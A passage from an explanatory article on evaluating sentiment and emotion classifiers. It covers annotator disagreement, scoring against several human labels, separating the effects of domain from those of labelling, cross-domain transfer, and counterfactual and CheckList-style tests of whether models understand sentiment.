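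The agreement rate doesn't depend on that assumption, so it can be compared with the rate for tweets. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues published counts of how often their five annotators agreed, which imply that two annotators gave a tweet the same label 61% to 65% of the time. That is about 25 points below the rate for SST-2. ChatGPT's score on SemEval tweets is lower than its score on film reviews by roughly the same amount. The match may be a coincidence, because Kenyon-Dean and colleagues used different tweets and gave annotators four labels, including "complicated", while SST-2 has two. Still, people evidently also find it harder to agree on tweets than on film reviews when they label them under the usual conditions.

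### Relabelled dialogue

*Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, by Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues, examines how many of language models' apparent errors on television dialogue reflect disagreement among people. The researchers began with an ordinary zero-shot test, in which four open models received each line with all the earlier lines of the conversation and chose one emotion.

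| Model | Weighted F1, MELD | Weighted F1, EmoryNLP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Qwen's MELD score is suspicious because its F1 for joy was zero, while the other models had 0.54 to 0.60. Qwen recognised anger and surprise as well as the other models did, so it should have recognised some joy too. It may have answered with a word such as "happiness" that the scoring program did not accept. If its F1 for joy had been similar to the other models', its weighted F1 would have been about 0.62.

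All four models made more mistakes on lines with negations, exclamations or interjections. The researchers suspected the labels were at fault, partly because such different models failed on the same kinds of line. That is weak evidence, since models trained on similar text can share a weakness. For a better test, they drew 200 lines from each of four datasets, had four people label each line again, and counted the original label as a fifth vote.

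Annotators agreed strongly on only 35% of lines, where strong agreement apparently means at least four matching votes out of five. Most of those lines were neutral. Average kappa was 0.43 on MELD, 0.29 on DailyDialog, 0.27 on IEMOCAP and 0.14 on EmoryNLP. The researchers chose a sample that covered every emotion. If this gave rare emotions more than their usual share, the full datasets would show somewhat more agreement, because annotators agreed least on emotions such as fear and disgust. Many disputed lines had an unclear purpose or several purposes, and no word that named a feeling.

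The researchers then counted a model's answer as correct if it matched any of the five human labels. Under this rule, eight models scored between 0.79 and 0.93 on MELD. These scores are higher than the 0.53 to 0.63 of the first test, but the difference doesn't necessarily mean that most of the answers marked wrong in that test were right.

That conclusion would be premature, because accepting any annotator's label also makes the test much easier to pass by guessing. If five people label the text with the 60/30/10 split, at least one calls it negative 99% of the time, neutral 83% of the time and positive 41% of the time. A program that picks one of the three labels at random would be right 74% of the time, instead of 33%. A program that always answers "neutral" would be right 83% of the time, even though most people consider the text negative. Guessing helps less on MELD, which has seven emotions.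 But a random answer is still right 29% of the time if a line's five votes include two different emotions and 43% if they include three, compared with 14% when only one label counts.

The results for EmoryNLP suggest that this effect is large. The models did far worse on EmoryNLP than on MELD in the ordinary test, but under the any-label rule they scored 0.74 to 0.93, almost the same as on MELD. People disagree more about EmoryNLP's lines, so each line probably has more acceptable answers. The models also favoured safe answers. On MELD, 83% of the answers they agreed on were neutral or positive emotions.

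The first set of MELD scores also covers the whole test set, while the second covers only the 200 relabelled lines. Only some of the models appear in both tests, and the first test used weighted F1 while the second used accuracy. Ben Khalifa and colleagues give no chance score. Scoring the same models on the same 200 lines by both rules, and comparing them with a program that always answers "neutral", would show how many of the errors were defensible.

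Instead of paying people to relabel every line, the researchers propose using a language model to judge whether each emotion, considered separately, is plausible for the line. On MELD, six of these judges matched the human labels in 72% to 82% of decisions, with kappas of 0.40 to 0.56. The study also reports low false-positive rates, but in every row these equal one minus the accuracy. They may therefore not be real false-positive rates, so it is unclear how often the judges approve an emotion that no person chose.

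### Scoring against everyone's answers

A stricter way to allow for disagreement is to compare the model's probabilities with the shares of people who chose each label. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For human shares p and model probabilities q, it uses their average, m = (p + q) / 2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m).

The sums run over the labels. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. Three models might do as follows on the text with the 60/30/10 split.

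| Model's probabilities (negative / neutral / positive) | Top answer | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 55% / 35% / 10% | negative | 0.002 |
| 100% / 0% / 0% | negative | 0.24 |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | positive | 0.76 |

The first two models have the same accuracy, but the divergence gives a better score to the one whose output reflects that many readers would call the text neutral. Unlike the any-label rule, it also gives a worse score to a model that answers "positive" when only a few people might.

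Current models do not do well by this standard. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models with 8 billion parameters on 2,000 GoEmotions comments. Each model labelled each comment 40 times at various temperatures, and the researchers treated the distribution of its answers as its probabilities. The models' average divergence from the human answers was between 0.45 and 0.59, compared with 0.30 for a small RoBERTa model fine-tuned on GoEmotions.

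The researchers also measured whether models were less certain about the comments that people disagreed on. They calculated the entropy of each set of answers, which is zero if all the answers are the same and grows as they spread out. The correlation between human and model entropy was 0.20 to 0.24 for the four prompted models and 0.47 for RoBERTa. A prompted model's uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to whether people would disagree.

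The models were better at identifying emotions that people express with obvious words. The correlation between how often people and models chose a label was 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, but no higher than 0.18 for realisation. On EmoBank, the models' valence ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.49 to 0.67, compared with 0.19 to 0.34 for the other two scales, arousal and dominance. Valence is the scale closest to positive and negative sentiment, so the mismatch between models and people may be smaller on an ordinary sentiment benchmark.

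Some of the mismatch comes from the method. Three to five votes give only a rough picture of human opinion, which would weaken the correlation even for a perfect model. RoBERTa was tested on the same rough data and did twice as well, but the researchers drew the comments from the whole dataset, so it had probably seen many of them in training. Asking a model directly what share of people would choose each label might also give better estimates than sampling it repeatedly. None of the prompted models was among the strongest of 2026.

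A low divergence can also be misleading. Qwen3-8B had the lowest divergence of the four prompted models, which Inoshita and colleagues attribute to cautious answers that avoid large errors. On EmoBank, its ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale, and it had the smallest average error but the weakest correlation with people's valence ratings.

### One label or several

There are good reasons to keep a single gold label. Most users need a single decision, such as whether to send a message to the complaints team. Accuracy against one label is easy to understand and to compare with older results. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and a benchmark that scores models against every vote rewards them for predicting annotators' mistakes. Vote shares are also imprecise when a text has few annotators. If annotators in general would split 60/30/10 on a text, three votes cannot reproduce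 that split, and about a quarter of the time all three would agree. The majority label is still a fair guess at the most common reading.

These arguments support publishing a majority label, but not discarding the individual votes. A benchmark can release both, as Kenyon-Dean and colleagues did with their tweets. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) points out that several research groups have used individual annotators' labels to train better models.

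Annotators' individual votes can matter even to someone who needs a single decision. Suppose overlooking a complaint costs a company four times as much as checking a harmless message. The company should then check every message with more than a 20% chance of being a complaint. That includes a message that 30% of readers would take as a complaint, but its majority label is "no complaint", and a model that learned to imitate such labels with full confidence would not flag it.

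A model may predict the majority label better if it is trained on the share of annotators who chose each label. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model in two ways on ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Training on the majority label raised accuracy from 60% to 70% but moved the model's probabilities further from the annotators' shares. Training on the shares, with extra weight on disputed items, raised accuracy to 77% and halved the distance between the probabilities and the shares. ChaosNLI doesn't test sentiment, though, and few sentiment datasets have close to 100 votes per text. On GoEmotions, which has far fewer, the two kinds of training gave similar accuracy.

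Collecting that many votes for a whole benchmark would be expensive, but a few hundred test items would be enough for a useful estimate of the highest achievable score. For the SemEval tweets, this estimate would show whether a model with 70% accuracy could improve by 5 points or by 25.

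## Telling the effect of domain from the effect of labels

IMDb, the SemEval tweets and MELD differ both in their texts and in how they were labelled. Because these two possible causes change together, they are confounded, and it's impossible to tell from the scores alone how much of a gap comes from each.

### The parts of a domain

A domain is the kind of text a benchmark samples. It has several parts, which can change separately.

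| Part | IMDb | SemEval-2017 tweets | MELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | films | topics in the news | the daily lives of six friends |
| Length | 293 tokens on average | a sentence or two | eight words on average |
| Style | written reviews | informal posts | scripted speech |
| Single target | the film | sometimes | rarely |
| Missing context | little | the news, earlier posts | voices, faces, earlier lines |
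| Date of writing | 2011 or earlier | around 2017 | 1994 to 2004 |

A model's score may barely drop when little besides the subject changes. Rønningstad, Storset and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Feelings*, fine-tuned Norwegian models on patient survey comments about family doctors and mental health care. Both sets of comments had the same four possible labels (positive, negative, mixed and neutral). NorBERT3 Large had a weighted F1 of 84.9 on the mental health comments after training on the comments about doctors, compared with 84.6 after training on the mental health comments. On the comments about doctors, it scored 4.6 points lower after training on the mental health comments than after training on the comments about doctors.

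Two sets of texts can share a subject and still differ in how well they prepare a classifier. In a master's thesis at Vilnius University, Emilija Rizgelytė (2026) trained simple word-based classifiers on several sources and tested them on IMDb with two labels. One classifier's accuracy was 86.2% after training on IMDb, 83.2% after Amazon product reviews, 76.5% after Rotten Tomatoes sentences and 70.3% after tweets. Training on product reviews therefore worked better than training on Rotten Tomatoes, even though Rotten Tomatoes is also about films. The product reviews may resemble IMDb more in length and style, but the Amazon set was also nearly 40 times as large as the Rotten Tomatoes set, which could explain the result by itself. Deleting subject words such as "actor" and "scene" made no statistically significant difference.

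### Two comparisons and a worked example

A researcher can separate the effect of domain from the effect of labels by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Star ratings are useful for comparing domains because customers rate books and blenders on the same scale. To compare labels, researchers can relabel the same text, as MELD's annotators did when they used video to relabel lines from EmotionLines. SST-2 and SST-5 also help with this comparison because they use different sets of categories for text from the same source.

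A complete design combines both comparisons. Suppose researchers collect film reviews and tweets and ask each writer whether their text is positive, negative or neutral. Strangers then answer the same question about the same texts, and the researchers score one model against both sets of labels. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| | Writers' labels | Strangers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90% | 84% |
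| Tweets | 80% | 66% |

Each column shows the effect of the text. Moving from reviews to tweets costs 10 points with the writers' labels and 18 with the strangers'. Each row shows the effect of the labels, which is 6 points for reviews and 14 for tweets. The interaction is the difference between the two text effects:

interaction = (84 − 66) − (90 − 80) = 8 points.

Subtracting the two label effects also gives an interaction of 8. Strangers' labels therefore lower accuracy more on tweets than on reviews, perhaps because strangers can rarely tell what a tweet refers to.

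An ordinary comparison of benchmarks uses only the top left and bottom right cells, which differ by 24 points. Of these, 10 come from the text, 6 come from the labels, and 8 appear only when both change. Attributing all 24 to the difficulty of tweets would greatly overstate that difficulty, since the same model loses only 10 points on tweets when the writers supply the labels.

The size of an interaction also depends on the unit of measurement. With the strangers' labels, the model's odds of being correct (correct answers per wrong answer) fall by 42% on reviews, from 9 to 5.25, and by 51% on tweets, from 4 to 1.94. These two effects are much closer in size than the corresponding drops in accuracy, which are 6 and 14 points. The same proportional change in odds changes accuracy less when a model starts near 100%, because it makes few errors to begin with.

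### Training on one domain and testing on another

Cross-domain experiments measure two quantities that are easy to confuse. Transfer loss is how much worse a classifier does on a test set when it was trained on another domain instead of the same one. Zero-shot variation is how much one model's scores differ across domains when it has not been trained for the task. Transfer loss can be large even between two equally easy domains if people express sentiment differently in each.

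Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, studied transfer between product types using Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Each product type had 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, labeled by star rating. *Open Set Domain Adaptation for Image and Action Recognition* (2019) reports accuracies on these reviews for a linear classifier that used only 400 words. The classifier scored 83.1% on kitchen appliances after training on electronics, and 73.3% on DVDs after training on kitchen appliances. Without scores for classifiers trained on the tested product, it is unclear how much of this difference of about 10 points is transfer loss and how much comes from DVD reviews being harder to classify.

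A set of Marathi texts makes the distinction much clearer. Pingle, Vyawahare and colleagues (2023), in *L3Cube-MahaSent-MD*, collected 15,000 items of each of three kinds: sentences from film reviews, tweets of at most 15 words, and *Friends* subtitles machine-translated from English. Four native speakers labelled the items positive, negative or neutral, with a kappa of 0.86, and each set has equal numbers of the three labels. Somani, Babare and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Domain Transfer in Low-Resource Sentiment Analysis*, report the accuracy of a Marathi BERT-family model for every combination of training and test domain.

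| Training texts | Tested on film reviews | Tested on general tweets | Tested on subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78.5% | 66.5% | 61.7% |
| General tweets | 67.1% | 78.8% | 67.7% |
| Subtitles | 70.3% | 72.8% | 79.1% |

When the training and test texts come from the same domain, the scores for film reviews, subtitles and tweets are practically equal, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. These scores are identical to the 2023 scores, so the two sets count as one measurement. A model trained on film reviews scores 17.3 points lower on subtitles and 12.3 lower on tweets than models trained on those texts. A model trained on subtitles transfers best, losing 8.2 points on film reviews and 6.0 on tweets. It also scores higher on general tweets (72.8%) than a model trained on a separate set of political tweets (69.9%).

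These losses may come partly from slight differences in the labelling rules, not only from the texts. For short subtitles, annotators judged the words and ignored the context, so "Yes" counted as positive. In reviews, a sentence that reported a bad event in the film's story counted as negative. A model trained on reviews cannot learn that "Yes" on its own is positive.

The equal scores are more surprising because ChatGPT's scores on English film reviews and tweets differ by about 25 points. Three other models that Pingle and colleagues fine-tuned on the Marathi texts also had gaps of only 1.6 to 5.2 points, and each did best on subtitles. So tweets and sitcom dialogue are not always harder than film reviews. But the Marathi study removed several of the usual differences between these domains. Its reviews are single sentences, and its annotators labelled a tweet neutral if they could not work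 out the context. They also labelled subtitles from the words alone, so a text-only model had the same evidence they did.

Rønningstad and colleagues tested NorBERT3 Large on patient comments and on professional reviews of films, restaurants and other products. Training on the other kind of text lowered the model's weighted F1 by a similar amount on both. On the comments, it scored 85.2 after training on comments and 66.4 after training on reviews. On the reviews, it scored 78.9 after training on reviews and 59.2 after training on comments.

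Both sets use the same four labels, but 47% of the review sentences are neutral, compared with 12% of the patient comments. The model trained on reviews labelled 39% of the negative comments correctly and 59% as neutral, while the model trained on comments labelled 92% correctly. On neutral comments, the model trained on reviews did better, with 95% correct against 69%. Its training had apparently biased it towards the neutral label. Part of the 18.8-point loss therefore comes from how common each label was in training, and might shrink if both training sets had the same balance of labels.

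Training on several domains reduces transfer loss. In the Marathi experiments, a model trained on both film reviews and political tweets scored 73.0% on subtitles, compared with 61.7% and 60.6% for models trained on either alone. Somani and colleagues credit the variety of the training data, but combining the two sets also doubled the amount of data. Training on a mixed set of the usual 12,000 items would show how much the variety contributes.

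### Language models without further training

Zero-shot models have no training domain in this sense, though they may have seen far more of some kinds of text than others. Their scores vary little across reviews of different products. In *Sentiment Analysis in the Age of Generative AI*, Krugmann and Hartmann (2024) tested GPT-4 on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and household goods, with two labels. Its accuracy ranged from 94.5% to 96.5%, which is within the margin of error for about 200 reviews of each type. GPT-3.5 varied more, from 85.0% on books to 93.0% on household goods. Both models scored close to their overall averages on headphone reviews from 2022, chosen because they were newer than the models' training data, so more recent writing apparently did not lower accuracy there.

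*RoIt-XMASA* (Avram, Antonie and colleagues, 2026) repeated the star-rating design with Italian and Romanian reviews of books, films and music. The models had to tell apart 1, 2, 4 and 5 stars, so the scores are much lower. Zero-shot, Llama 3.1 8B got 58.2% right on books, 60.1% on music and 62.5% on films. Three other open models of similar size also scored lowest on books and highest on films, each with a gap of about 4 points. Film reviews were the shortest, averaging 42 tokens against more than 70 for the others, so greater length can't explain the higher scores on films. Translation might explain the differences, because all the Romanian music reviews and some of the book reviews were translated from English.

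How difficult a domain is depends partly on the method. Film reviews, for example, have not always been easy to classify. Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002) noted in *Thumbs up?* that Peter Turney had found them the hardest of several domains, with an accuracy of 65.8% on 120 reviews.

Transfer loss can be tiny even when researchers train a classifier on top of a language model. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) left Qwen2.5-3B unchanged and trained only a small classifier, whose input was how much higher the model scored "positive" than "negative". On 20,000 Amazon reviews, the version trained on film sentences from SST-2 was 95.9% accurate and the version trained on tweets was 95.8% accurate. The classifier had to learn little more than the cutoff between the two labels, so it could pick up little that was specific to films or tweets.

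Losses are larger when training changes the whole model. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compared zero-shot systems with fine-tuned BERT-type models on ten sets of social media texts in five languages, using the labels joy, sadness, anger and fear. The three best zero-shot systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, scored on average about one macro F1 point below models fine-tuned on the tested dataset, though the true gap could be 4 or 5 points. They scored 8 to 15 points above models fine-tuned on a different dataset. A company with no labelled texts of its own would therefore do better to prompt a strong model than to reuse a classifier trained on another dataset.

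On individual datasets, however, either approach could outperform the other by up to 22 points. The ten datasets differ in both source and annotation scheme, so a model fine-tuned on one may have learned its annotators' habits as well as its vocabulary. These losses, like the gap between IMDb and SemEval, combine the effects of text and labels.

### What happens when the neutral class goes

Krugmann and Hartmann's scores come closest to filling the two-by-two table with real data. They tested GPT-4 on 16 two-class datasets and four three-class datasets, and gave each class the same number of texts so that uneven classes can't distort the comparison. Averaging their published accuracies by type of text gives the following.

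| GPT-4, zero-shot | Positive and negative | With neutral added |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 94.3% (11 datasets) | 90.7% (2 datasets) |
| Tweets | 90.5% (5 datasets) | 74.5% (2 datasets) |

Tweets are a little harder to classify than reviews when every text is clearly positive or negative, and much harder when neutral texts are included. The gap between reviews and tweets is about 4 points with two classes and 16 with three, an interaction of 12 points between domain and labels. For GPT-3.5 the gap grows from 7 to 24 points, and for Llama 2 from 8 to about 28.

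Khan and colleagues' results with newer models are consistent with the two-class column. They removed the neutral tweets from TweetEval, which uses the SemEval labels, and compared zero-shot accuracy on 600 tweets and 600 film sentences. Qwen2.5-3B scored 87.5% on the tweets and 91.0% on the film sentences, and the 0.5B version scored 87.2% and 89.5%. Differences this small between tweets and film sentences could be due to chance.

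Neither study holds the text fixed, though. Leaving out the neutral class removes the neutral tweets as well as one of the answers, and those tweets may be hard to classify regardless of how many labels are allowed. In Krugmann and Hartmann's data, the two-class and three-class columns also come from different datasets, and each three-class cell covers only two datasets. A cleaner test would give a model the same positive and negative tweets twice, once with "neutral" among the permitted answers and once without.

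### Earlier turns in a conversation

The amount of context is one part of a domain that a researcher can change without collecting new texts. *How to Retrieve Examples in In-context Learning to Improve Conversational Emotion Recognition* reports how well Llama 3.1 8B labelled lines of conversation as happy, sad, neutral or angry when given up to 20 earlier turns with each line. The table gives macro F1 and the share of neutral lines, which was calculated from the published counts.

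| Dataset | No earlier turns | 10 earlier turns | Neutral lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 0.465 | about 0.567 | 24% |
| MELD | 0.576 | about 0.50 | 57% |
| EmoryNLP | 0.547 | about 0.50 | 41% |

On IEMOCAP, adding five earlier turns as context raised the score to 0.536, and the gains levelled off after ten turns. On MELD and EmoryNLP, the model did best with no context.

One explanation is the number of speakers. IEMOCAP's conversations have two, so each speaker is usually answering the previous turn. Scenes in *Friends* often have several characters, and a joke between two of them may reveal little about how a third feels.

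Different labelling methods are a less likely cause, because giving the model earlier turns lowered its score both on MELD, which was labelled from video, and on EmoryNLP, which was labelled from scripts. The drop on EmoryNLP is odd in any case, because its annotators could see the surrounding dialogue, so the same dialogue should have helped the model.

The scoring rule may explain part of the pattern. The researchers counted any answer outside the four emotions, such as "surprised", as neutral, which is the gold label for more than half of the MELD lines but less than a quarter of those from IEMOCAP. They suspect that the model gave more answers outside the four when it had less context. Counting these answers as errors would show whether context actually lowers accuracy on MELD. The result also comes from a single small model, and a larger one might make better use of the earlier turns.

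### Weighing text against labels

A regression by Krugmann and Hartmann offers some evidence that the text of tweets lowers accuracy. With length, number of classes and several features of wording held constant, the odds of a correct answer were about 65% lower for a tweet than for a review. At that ratio, a model that gets 95% of reviews right would get about 87% of comparable tweets right. But the regression does not control for where the labels came from. If most review labels came from ratings and most tweet labels came from annotators, the 65% includes the effect of that difference.

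Aarab's tests also suggest that the type of text affects accuracy, since short sentences from financial news were easier to classify than tweets, even though both sets use three labels. However, different people labelled the two sets under different instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the text.

Two results suggest that the labels cause the gap. It becomes small without the neutral class, and the scores in Marathi are equal. The Marathi annotators had a rule for tweets with unclear context, while SemEval's workers had to decide for themselves whether such a tweet was neutral.

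These results favour an interaction between labels and domain over either explanation alone. GPT-4's accuracy drops only a little when a neutral class is added to reviews, where the target is obvious, or when it classifies tweets that are all positive or negative. Most of the drop appears when a model has to decide whether a short text with no clear target expresses any sentiment. This estimate is rough because it comes from a handful of datasets and from models released in 2023.

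Existing datasets fill most of the cells that a proper test would need, but not with matching texts.

| | Labels from the writer | Labels from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | IMDb | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
| Social media posts | Sentiment140's training tweets | SemEval |
| Television dialogue | none | EmotionLines, MELD, EmoryNLP |

The dialogue row can't be completed, because characters can't label their own lines. Film reviews come closest to a matched pair, since the treebank has outsiders' labels for Rotten Tomatoes sentences that were previously labelled according to their critics' verdicts. For social media, Li and colleagues' dataset has labels from both the posts' writers and outsiders, but the labels are for emotions instead of polarity. No study appears to have tested the same language model on both film reviews and tweets, with each text labelled by its writer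 and by outsiders using the same three categories.

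## Whether accuracy shows that a model understands sentiment

A model that labels 96% of film reviews correctly seems to understand what reviewers think of films. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The gold labels record the sentiment of the texts.
2. A model cannot find the answers by a shortcut, such as counting words.
3. The model has not learned the answers from its training data.
4. The test texts represent the uses that the claim covers.

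MELD's labels depend partly on the actors' voices, so accuracy on MELD is not a reliable test of whether a model that reads only the script understands sentiment. Accuracy drops from film reviews to tweets, which shows that results on film reviews don't represent every use. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether a model relies on shortcuts or learned the test answers during training.

In a practical sense, a model understands the sentiment of a text if it can do what a competent reader can do. Such a reader notices that "not bad" is mild praise, that "thanks for losing my luggage" is a complaint, and that a diner liked the food but not the service. The reader also knows that "he's finally gone" could be happy or sad, depending on who left. If someone rewrites a review to reverse its sentiment, the reader's answer changes, but it stays the same if only the title of the film under review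 changes. This definition leaves aside questions that no accuracy figure could settle: whether a model feels anything, whether a program that handles only text can grasp meaning, and whether understanding requires reaching answers the way people do.

### Word counts and edited reviews

A classifier that ignored word order reached 87.8% on IMDb in 2011, so most of the reviews can be classified without following the sentences. ChatGPT's 94.2% is less impressive when compared with that score than with the majority baseline. It closes 89% of the gap between the majority baseline and a perfect score, but only 52% of the gap between word counting and a perfect score. If wrong labels limit a perfect reader to about 98.2%, ChatGPT closes 62% of the gap between word counting and that limit.

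Counting words can be a reasonable way to classify sentiment, because people express opinions with words such as "dull" and "superb". But a classifier also picks up words that are merely more common in positive or negative reviews. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, found that a word-count classifier treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. The word "horror" would therefore push the classifier towards a negative label even if the reviewer loved the film.

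To test how much classifiers depend on such words, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 65 cents per review to reverse the sentiment of about 2,400 IMDb reviews. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One replaced "thoroughly captivating" with "thoroughly mind numbing". Others added qualifiers, put praise in sarcastic quotation marks, or changed the rating stated in a review from "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on 19,000 unedited reviews.

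| Classifier | Original reviews | Edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (word counts) | 87.8% | 60.9% |
| Naive Bayes (word counts) | 84.3% | 42.8% |
| Bi-LSTM (reads words in order) | 86.3% | 68.0% |
| BERT | 93.2% | 88.3% |

Naive Bayes did worse than random guessing because an edited review keeps most of its original words, which are still associated with the old label. BERT's accuracy fell by only 5 points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT's earlier training on a much larger body of text helped, because the chance patterns in IMDb may not hold in that text.

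The passages that the editors left unchanged could fit either a positive or a negative review, but they still carried a weak signal about the label. Three of the simpler classifiers, trained only on those passages, were right 58% to 60% of the time.

Adding the edited reviews to BERT's training data raised its accuracy on edited reviews to 93.9% without lowering it on the originals. Some of that gain could come from learning the editors' habits, since BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. But the edited reviews also improved accuracy on SemEval-2017 tweets, which nobody had edited. BERT scored 82.9% on the tweets after training on 3,400 reviews, half of them edited, and 79.3% after training on 3,400 originals.

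For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), researchers wrote new edits of the same 488 test reviews. A contrast set is a test item together with slightly changed versions, which usually have a different label. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions. The edits made little difference to people's accuracy. Researchers who had not written them scored 94.3% on a sample of originals and 93.9% on the edited versions.

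BERT classified both the original and the edited review correctly in 77.8% of pairs, so it failed on 22.2%. It misclassified 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited reviews. These error rates add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the share of pairs it failed, so it can hardly ever have been wrong on both versions. Because the two versions have opposite labels, getting only one wrong means giving both the same answer, which is what BERT did in nearly all the pairs it failed.

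Gardner and colleagues think this kind of consistency is closer than accuracy to what researchers mean by "language understanding". They warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that a model has missed something, but a perfect score can't rule out gaps, because nobody can write every possible edit.

### Testing one skill at a time

Edited reviews show that a model fails, but not always which skill it lacks. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for testing skills such as handling negation separately. It has three kinds of test:

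- A minimum functionality test uses many simple sentences built from a template. For example, "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" produces "I didn't love the food."
- An invariance test changes a detail that should not matter, such as the name of a city.
- A directional test adds a phrase with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

Invariance and directional tests need no gold labels, because they compare a model's answers with each other.

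Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as well as BERT and its successor RoBERTa. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2, where BERT scored 92.7% and RoBERTa 94.8%. The table shows how often each system failed some of the template tests.

| Example | Three commercial services | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 19–54% | 13% | 3% |
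| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 90–100% | 85% | 7% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98–100% | 74% | 30% |
| "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty." | 45–68% | 39% | 30% |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 82–97% | 55% | 55% |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 37–42% | 19% | 11% |

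Negation appears in 18% of SST-2's development sentences, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly. It probably did better on these than on the templates because real sentences offer other clues. In an invented example such as "not funny, just loud and tired", a model can ignore "not" and still answer "negative". Even a separate accuracy figure for sentences with negation would therefore have overstated how well BERT handled negation.

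The failure rates don't estimate how often a model would be wrong on real text. Ribeiro and colleagues published a selection of tests with high failure rates, and each template produces many near-identical sentences, so misreading one pattern can push a rate close to 100%. Few people write sentences like the ones in these tests. BERT and RoBERTa were also trained on film reviews and tested on sentences about airlines. Still, any fluent reader would pass, so the failures are evidence against the claim that these models understood sentiment as a reader does.

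Some failures were also unrelated to grammar. BERT classified plain statements of identity, such as "I am a black woman", as negative when the identity was black, atheist, gay or lesbian, and as positive when it was Asian or straight.

Training on more sentiment tasks did not remove the problem with negation. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) examines two classifiers that scored 92.4% and 91.0% on SST-2, and both failed consistently on some forms of negation. The better one was a large RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 15 sentiment tasks.

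### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent language models are far more capable than the classifiers of 2020, but recent tests are smaller or concern related tasks. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) applied tests modelled on CheckList to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They changed each of 50 chat messages in seven ways and checked whether the model's answer changed when it should have and otherwise stayed the same. Pass rates ranged from 82% to 90% for GPT-4o and from 74% to 94% for Gemini. With 50 messages, a pass rate of 84% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so most of the differences between the skills tested could be due to chance.

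Several of the published failures are debatable. One model changed its answer from negative to neutral when "The traffic is heavy" became "She thinks the traffic is heavy." Racharak and colleagues see possible gender stereotyping, but the edit also turned the writer's own complaint into a report of someone else's opinion, which can reasonably be labelled neutral. Testing a version with "He thinks" would have distinguished between the two explanations. In another test, a typing error turned "tired" into "tried", which is a different word. GPT-4o also changed its answer from neutral to negative when "really hungry" became "really starving", as many people would.

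A larger gap appears in aspect-based sentiment analysis, where a model judges the opinion about one part of a product, such as a laptop's battery. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports 87.2% accuracy on ordinary test items but 62.8% on pairs with edited versions. Adding edited examples to the training data raised accuracy on the pairs by 11.8 points but ordinary accuracy by only 1.2, so ordinary accuracy barely reflected the improvement.

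Negation remains hard for some models too, at least outside sentiment classification. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested six base models, which have not been further trained to act as chatbots. Their accuracy was at least 88.7% on prompts without negation and well below that on prompts with it. Their sensitivity to negation was above 95%, so the word "not" did affect them, but often too little or in the wrong way to produce the right answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly between negation with a prefix, as in "unlikely", and negation with "not", even when the meaning was the same. The same paper cites earlier work in which training models to follow instructions reduced their trouble with negation, so results for base models may not apply to chatbots.

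*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) found no reliance on shortcuts in sentiment classifiers. The researchers had a language model propose surface patterns that might give away the label, such as the presence of certain words, and a program kept the ten patterns most strongly linked to a label in each dataset. They then removed a pattern from a text while preserving its meaning and checked whether BERT's answer changed. Of the patterns common enough to test, BERT depended on none of the five in SST-2 and none of the eight in IMDb, but it depended on nine of ten in a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

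Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because people use sentiment words to express what the task measures. But the design can't rule out word counting. If an edit preserves the meaning by replacing "awful" with "dreadful", a word-counting model that has learned both words will give the same answer as before. The result shows that BERT did not depend on particular words, which is weaker than showing that it understood the sentences. It also comes from a single training run, and the method can't detect shortcuts based on topic or style.

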